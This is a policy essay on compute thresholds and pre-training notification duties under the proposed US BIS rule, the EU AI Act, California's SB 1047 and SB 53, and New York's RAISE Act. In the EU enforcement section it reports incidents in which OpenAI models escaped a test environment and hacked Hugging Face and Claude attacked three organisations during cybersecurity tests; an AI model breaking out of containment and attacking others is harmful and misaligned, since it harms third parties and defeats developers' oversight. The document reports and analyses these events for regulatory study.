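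Suppose a company expected to receive a cluster at the threshold on 1 October and to start training on 1 November. It would declare the cluster on 15 April, six and a half months before training, and the run on 15 July. The run would pass 10^26 operations around the end of November. By then BIS could have asked questions, received answers and followed up.

The schedule worked less well for a decision made between two reporting dates. A company that already owned the cluster could decide on 20 July to start a run on 1 August, finish it by the end of the month, and not have to report it until 15 October. Few large pre-training runs happen that quickly, but later rounds of training can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a remedy in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). It wanted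 extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened, and a reporting frequency based on the usual length of large runs.

The proposal defined training to include pre-training and fine-tuning, but it applied the threshold to a "training run" and did not explain when two stages counted as one run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might have argued that neither run needed a notice. The proposal did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a company that counted the pair as one would have halved its total.

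The duty under section 4.2(a) of the order and the proposed rule was to provide information, and neither gave BIS the power to approve or stop a training run. Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that a company that failed to comply could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

### Objections to the burden and to disclosing plans

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, called this a vast underestimate, and SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also thought it too low. The Chamber (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024) explained that a report would need work from lawyers and from the teams that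 run the clusters, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand for compute.

They may well have been right, but none of the three gave its own figure. If each company needed ten times as long as BIS estimated, at an assumed $300 an hour, it would spend about $1 million a year. That is small compared with the $70 million Heim and Koessler give for renting the chips for one run at the threshold. SIIA's concern for start-ups is also hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that only well-resourced technology companies could reach the thresholds.

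The Chamber wanted annual reports, and CCIA and SIIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual ones. With reports twice a year, a six-month forecast covers exactly the time until the next report. With annual reports, a run planned and started in the second half of the year could finish before the government heard of it, unless the forecast also covered twelve months. Quarterly reports would have covered most planned activities twice, so BIS could have seen when plans changed.

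The trade associations had a stronger argument about secrecy. A competitor or foreign intelligence service could learn from such a notice what a company was about to train, where its chips were, and how it protected the weights. BIS proposed to receive the notices by email. SIIA objected that sending an encrypted attachment and then its password to the same inbox would offer little protection if someone broke into it, and suggested a secure portal and isolated storage. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but that would not have prevented theft. The government could have fixed these security problems and still required advance notice.

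CCIA, which supported the rule's aim, and SIIA also asked for a standard way to measure training compute. A standard method would have mattered most for training runs planned close to the threshold.

The developers' own requests were modest. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reporting, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of its information. OpenAI wanted standardised questions relevant to national security and limits on how the government could use the answers. Neither opposed mandatory reporting in principle. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and the rule would have bound their competitors too.

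Several supporters wanted the rule to go further. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended a confidential reporting channel for employees of AI companies and a chip registry to track large collections of hardware. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed a way for staff and third parties to report voluntarily. These additions would have given BIS sources of information other than the companies whose plans it was trying to check.

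### The dispute over legal authority

Congress had not passed a law about reporting AI training, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 authorises the president to obtain information needed to administer the Act, including by studying whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable and secure they were, and whether an enemy could use them.

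Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called this a misuse of emergency powers and asked BIS to withdraw the rule. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objected in remarks to Politico that the Act concerns production, not restriction. An article in Lawfare argues that section 705 belongs to a part of the Act that Congress meant mainly for administration, and that using it to govern frontier models conflicts with that minor role.

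Bullock replies that section 705 is broadly worded and does not prohibit continuous surveys. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS had also used its survey power to study the AI industry once before, in 1994.

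Bullock also concedes that the proposal was new in an important way, because governments had mostly used section 705 for single studies of an industry, whereas this rule would have collected information indefinitely and let BIS change its questions as the technology developed. Bullock has the stronger argument on the wording of the statute. The critics' concern about a permanent system built on a general defence law is more a reason for Congress to act than to think the rule unlawful. The rule never became final, so it was never challenged in court as a binding regulation.

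### Revocation

Bullock expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* in the legal database Counsel Stack. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

The proposed rule seems to have lapsed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as a proposal. The rule would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but the table of contents in Counsel Stack's *Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections* ends at section 702.6.

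Trump could cancel the order without a vote in Congress or showing that the reports had been useless or too expensive. Companies had supplied the information in 2024, and most of the industry's criticisms concerned dates, definitions and data security, which BIS could have addressed in a final rule. The system was workable in principle, but it ended before anyone could learn how well a regulator would use regular notices of planned training runs.

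The revocation did not repeal section 705. In 2025 BIS was still seeking to renew the general clearance for industrial surveys that it had intended to use for the AI reports. A later administration could therefore have tried to revive the system without new legislation, as long as the Defense Production Act remained in force. Congress renews the Act for limited periods, and the latest extension LawAI records ends in September 2026. Trump's AI order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models.

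A statute would have been harder to undo. Three months before the revocation, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Even with a statute, an administration opposed to the policy could have enforced it weakly or asked few questions, but companies would still have had a legal duty to declare their plans.

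## The EU duty to notify before training is complete

The European Union put its reporting duty in a statute, the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer that expects to train such a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of knowing this. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and developers that pass it must also test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance and has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

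### The presumption and the deadline

*Article 51* of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Possible grounds include the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to *Recital 111*.

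The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify from the moment the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted words make this an advance duty. (A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.) *Recital 112* justifies the duty on the grounds that compute is allocated up front. It adds that early notice is especially important for models that a company plans to release openly, because safeguards are harder to apply afterwards. Recitals help courts to interpret the articles but are not binding.

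Article 55 contains the duties that follow, which the European Commission summarises in its answers to common questions. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

### From estimate to notice

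The Act does not define when a company "knows" that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should monitor its actual and expected compute throughout training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total passes the threshold or is going to pass it.

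The notice can be short, but it should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe the method, including any approximations. The provider may use either the model-based or the hardware-based formula, and every operation counts equally whatever number format the chips use. Providers submit their notices through the EU SEND platform, whereas the American proposal relied on email. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes EU SEND as protecting the confidentiality of documents.

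The provider's best judgement must be that its figure is accurate to within 30%. Suppose a company estimates that a run will take 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true total could then be as high as:

8 × 10^24 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The company does not have to notify at the outset because its estimate is below the threshold, even though the finished model may be 4% above it. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. The margin is also narrower than the average gap between the two standard estimation methods, so two companies with identical plans could reach different conclusions in good faith.

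The guidelines contain a second test that might cover some of these cases. Under this test, a company may have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A company with an estimate of 9.8 × 10^24 and a symmetrical margin of error has nearly an even chance of exceeding 10^25, so it would be prudent to notify. The chance is much smaller for an estimate of 8 × 10^24.

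The duty to keep monitoring compute partly corrects for estimation error, but the notice may come late. On a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 15 days. If a company extended the run to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would pass the threshold on day 18 and training would end on day 19. The company has two weeks to notify after deciding to extend the run, so if it decided on day 14, it could notify as late as day 28.

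Even a correct estimate does not guarantee notice before training. A cluster at the American reporting threshold could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Its owner could make the estimate the day before the run, finish training within the week and notify the AI Office afterwards, still within the two-week limit, though this would hardly meet the requirement to notify "without delay". If a run takes two to four months, a two-week delay leaves most of the training still to come. The moment Erben and colleagues prefer, when the developer commits its resources, would usually give the AI Office somewhat more time.

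### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including both pre-training and post-training. A developer therefore could not argue that the two stages are separate runs, as it might have under the proposed American rule.

| Use of compute | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters, at any stage | Yes | It contributes directly to capabilities |
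| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including examples the developer discards | Yes | The developer needed the whole batch to select the best examples |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new model or starts from | Yes | The new model builds on that training |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
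| Evaluations and red-team tests | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten counts the compute used to generate all 100, but it counts nothing if it abandons the experiment and uses none of the results. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts and then learns from them. The guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but the general rule appears to cover them.

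The exclusion for distillation matters more. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent. Suppose the student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A parent the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates 2 trillion of those tokens, and the developer does not publish them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so the six in the model-based formula becomes a two:

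2 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. If the developer also had to count the parent's training, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^25. The exclusion is practical because without it, even a very small student of a very large parent would always be above the threshold. But the student may inherit much of the parent's ability, which the count doesn't measure. The guidelines also treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so a company that distils its own notified model might have duties for the student, although the guidelines acknowledge that distillation makes the boundaries hard to draw.

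When a second company modifies the model, the European Commission normally treats that company as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the earlier example, the second company added 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, or 37.5% of the original, so it becomes a provider. Because it started from existing weights, it has to include the original compute in its notification, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If it had added only 2.5 × 10^24, or 31%, the total would still have been above the threshold, but apparently neither company would have had to notify.

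A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose.

### Contesting the presumption before the model exists

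A provider can argue in its notice that the model will not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Act treats this as an exception, and the provider has to supply the evidence. If the model has not been trained yet, the evidence has to be a forecast. The European Commission accepts benchmark scores predicted from scaling analyses, and strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use.

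A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could, for example, use small models to forecast the new model's benchmark scores, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, and show that the forecast scores are well below those of the leading models. The Commission would consider these forecasts together with how far the planned compute exceeds the threshold. It treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve, so a forecast that would have failed to rebut the presumption in 2024 could succeed in 2026.

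The provider has an incentive to forecast low scores, and even an honest forecast can miss improvements from post-training. The Commission therefore makes its acceptance conditional. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

Contesting the presumption does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it intends to reject them, it must first send a draft decision and hear the provider's reply. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a company that had stopped its safety work in the meantime would already be in breach.

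A company cannot avoid classification by planning safeguards, such as filtering dangerous requests or restricting who may use the model. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the company has to keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, because the classification obliges the company to maintain the safeguards. If promising them were enough to avoid classification, the company would have no duty to keep its promise. It can still use the same measures to comply with Article 55.

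### Duties while the model is in training

Under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and the company must assess risks and keep the model secure throughout that life. On this reading, it has to protect the first checkpoint as well as the finished weights.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter requires a Framework that describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five working days to give the AI Office access to the Framework. The Framework must also set trigger points for lighter evaluations during the model's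 life. The company can define these points by training compute, time or stage of development.

A fuller assessment comes before release. The company describes it in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that this report must also explain how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

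Suppose a company estimates its compute on 1 March and starts training on 10 March. It must notify by 15 March and, if it does so on that day, has until 12 April to confirm its Framework. If pre-training takes three months and post-training another two, it could release the model and submit the Model Report in August. The AI Office would then know the planned compute about five months before the company had to send it the main test results. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training, but the Code does not give it a role in every evaluation.

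*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties. The European Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

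### Notices and enforcement up to December 2026

The duties applied to companies during the first year, but the Commission could not enforce them. Companies that were training or planning an above-threshold model for the EU market on 2 August 2025 were expected to notify the Commission by 16 August. For models already on the market, such as Llama 3.1 405B, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

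Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool and that a panel of 60 independent experts has begun work. Both could help the Commission find companies that fail to notify. Supporters of the American rule had asked for a similar whistleblower channel for employees, without success.

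There is little public evidence about the notices. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published the list or the number of notices received. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies usually notify before training, during it or shortly before release, which is the main question about a duty to notify in advance.

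The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Before enforcement began, MLex reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The July 2025 guidelines also remain in place.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts give 29 August, apparently the date the Commission confirmed them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published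 summaries of their training data. As described, neither set concerned compute estimates or late notices.

The most serious cases did not begin with a notice either. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a configuration error at a testing partner had given Claude access to the real internet. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

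The Commission asked both companies for more information in the autumn and, KultureGeek reports, received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. Neither company has been fined.

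### Whether the research exemption covers unreleased models

Both companies could argue that the Act did not apply to these tests. Companies could make the same argument against the duty to give advance notice, since a model in training is still in development.

In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying argues that three provisions of the Act together make the duties on providers depend on release, so the law has a structural gap for powerful models that companies only test or use themselves. The first is the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The second, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Under the third, a company becomes a provider only by placing a model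 on the market.

Taken literally, this reading would make the words "will be met" in Article 52 almost redundant, because companies normally finish pre-training before they release a model. It also conflicts with Recital 112, which says that notices help the AI Office anticipate models coming to market. A more plausible reading is that a company has to notify during development if it intends to offer the model in the EU. The European Commission takes this view when it refers to companies training a model "with a view to placing it on the market".

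A company that expects to sell its model in Europe has good reason to notify on time, whatever it thinks of the exemption. Even if it persuaded a court that the Commission could not fine it while the model was still in development, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk once it was released, and fine the company for having failed to notify.

The harder case is a company that says it has no plans to release the model. This may be true for months before the company changes its plans. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A company can also keep a model permanently for its own staff, who may use it to develop the next one.

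#### Internal use as placing on the market

Pistillo argues that much of this internal use falls under the Act. Companies usually make a model useful by building it into a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to files and software tools. According to Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" can include supplying a system for one's own use. On this view, the Article 2(8) exemption covers only the period before any internal or external deployment, and it ends when employees start to use the model in their work.

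Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled scientific experiments from research aimed at products. A model trained to study how deception arises could qualify as scientific, but work on training the next commercial model more efficiently probably would not. He concedes that the comparison is only a starting point, since some scientific projects are enormous and basic research often ends up in products.

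Companies have a good reply in Recital 97, which also says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission concludes from this that using a model for essential internal processes does count as placing it on the market. A court would have to decide whether developing the next version of a product is essential to providing it. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) adds that the specific exception for systemic-risk models used solely for research appears only in the recitals and leaves unclear what counts as research before release. The exception is therefore a weak defence for companies, but the recital that supports Pistillo is no more binding.

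The Act's territorial scope is another obstacle. The Act applies to foreign companies when they place models on the EU market or put systems into service there. If a company in California uses a model only in California, the Commission needs some connection with the EU to apply the Act. Pistillo suggests that it might find one if staff in the EU use the system or its output. This would cover companies with European research offices, but a company could avoid it by keeping the model and its output outside the EU.

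#### The argument in the 2026 cases

The Commission has not taken Pistillo's broad view in public. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This position is hard to defend because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

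Bloomberg reports a different theory, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory fits the Act better, at least if the tested models were versions of models already on the market. Article 55 covers risks that arise from development, and the guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The companies could still reply that Article 2(8) exempts testing of a new model, and the guidelines cannot override an article of the Act.

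A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic on this theory would not settle when a company must notify the Commission of a planned training run, because both already sell models in the EU and have good reason to notify it of new ones they intend to sell. The Commission would have a much weaker case for requiring notice from a company that trained a model outside Europe solely for its own researchers there.

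## State laws in California and New York

California's law on frontier models covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not. It applies to any developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. An earlier California bill had the same threshold but would have required developers to take precautions before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed the current law a year later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

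### Precautions before training in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would calculate this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model.

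The $100 million cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost test. If the price of computation halves in two years, that figure rises to about 2.9 × 10^26. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, but it could not have removed the cost test, so it could not have extended the law to powerful models that cost less than $100 million to train.

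Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to shut the model down promptly, and the bill's definition of a "full shutdown" included stopping training. It would have needed a written safety and security protocol that described how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and send it to California's Attorney General.

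A company can do all of this without a model to test. But the bill did not require developers to report the planned compute or start date, so the Attorney General might have received the protocol without learning much about the training run.

The next duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything other than training and evaluating it. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A company would therefore have had to assess a new model before its engineers could use it to write code.

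Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill had separate duties for data-centre operators. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

### The governor's veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) accepts that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions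 or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the state has to regulate how developers build such systems. If it lets developers build unsafe systems and then restricts how people use them, he argued, it cannot enforce those restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

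Before training, nobody knows for certain who will use a model or which decisions it will influence, so a law that depends on those facts cannot require a company to protect the first checkpoint. Compute, along with the resulting cost, is the only practical measure of a model's likely power before training.

Newsom was right that size is an unreliable guide to danger, and several leading models of 2026 fall below 10^26 operations. This is a reason to add other triggers while keeping the compute threshold. Biden's order, for example, had a separate threshold for biological models, and a developer knows before training what kind of data it will use. SB 1047 had no such provision. Newsom's complaint that the bill covered even basic functions is also a weak objection to its security duties, because a thief can misuse a model's weights regardless of the developer's intended use.

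### SB 53 and the start of training

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to write a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

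Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" on the first day of a training run intended to use more than 10^26 operations, which can be weeks before the total reaches that threshold. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Without this definition, the law could be read as applying only once the total passes the threshold, because it defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A company that is still planning its first such run isn't covered, however firm its plans.

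As in the EU, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the European guidelines, SB 53 does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, shutdown ability and written safety protocol | No duty that depends on a planned run |
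| During training | Follow the protocol; report incidents within 72 hours | Report incidents within 15 days; large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Internal use | Assess the model first; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Release | Assess the model first; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments |
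| After release | Yearly audit and statement of compliance; incident reports | Yearly review of the framework; incident reports |

The framework requirement is the main duty that can apply during training. A large developer must describe how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, and protects the weights of unreleased models. SB 53 lets the developer choose its own measures and requires it to follow them, whereas SB 1047 would have required security appropriate to the model's risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 1.4% of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting chips for a training run at the threshold. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

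#### The revenue test

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) explains that lawmakers raised this figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents. A company can check its revenue before training, so the revenue test does not make coverage harder to predict.

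The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts some that could easily afford it, because revenue is a poor guide to whether a company can train a powerful model. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and almost no sales could rent the chips for more than ten training runs at the threshold. It would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a model on release, but would not need a framework or have to send the state summaries of internal risks. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

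#### Summaries of risk from internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This duty applies even if the developer never places the model on the market. If a company finished training a model in January, gave it to its engineers in February and released it in August, the state could receive two summaries before the release.

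The duty to send the office summaries of internal risk assessments has two weaknesses. It covers "any assessment", so the state depends on the developer to carry one out, although the developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal risks. The developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish the internal assessments.

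#### Revising the definition

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify.

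These criteria favour compute, but they come with an instruction to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of development. The department may find it difficult to satisfy both if the best models need less compute. It accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, lists the Legislature as the report's recipient. The department cannot change the threshold itself. SB 1047 would have let an agency do so by regulation, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, which lawmakers later removed.

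### What California lost and gained

The most serious loss is protection against theft during training. SB 1047 would have held every covered developer to a legal security standard from the first day of the training run. SB 53 lets each large company set its own standard and sets none for other developers. It also requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death, injury or a catastrophe, by which point early notice is of little use. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

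California's SB 53 also leaves out the earlier bill's requirement that companies be able to stop a training run, and its ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It requires companies to explain how they make these decisions but sets no limit on the risk.

In return, the state got a law the governor would sign. Most of its duties also apply to models that already exist, so companies can base their reports on test results instead of forecasts. The lighter duties fit Heim and Koessler's view of what a crude indicator can justify, and they may explain why Newsom accepted in 2025 the same compute threshold he had objected to in 2024.

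The trade was reasonable for decisions about release, which should depend on tests of the finished model, but much less so for security and shutdown, which are useful even if nobody can predict what the model will be able to do. Neither bill included the simplest early duty, a short notice of the planned training run. California's officials may therefore first learn of a new model from a summary of its internal use, months after the company committed the chips.

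### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes it as mainly a transparency bill, but it would also have banned developers from releasing models they found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 1047, the bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million.

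Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the Act's text with language from California's law, including its definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

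The amending bill, New York State Senate *S. 8828*, is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for internal risk summaries. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also added a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. This duty comes closest to the start of training because it covers development. But the Act requires the statement to include information about the company (its identity, addresses, owners and contacts) and nothing about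 the compute it plans to use for a training run.

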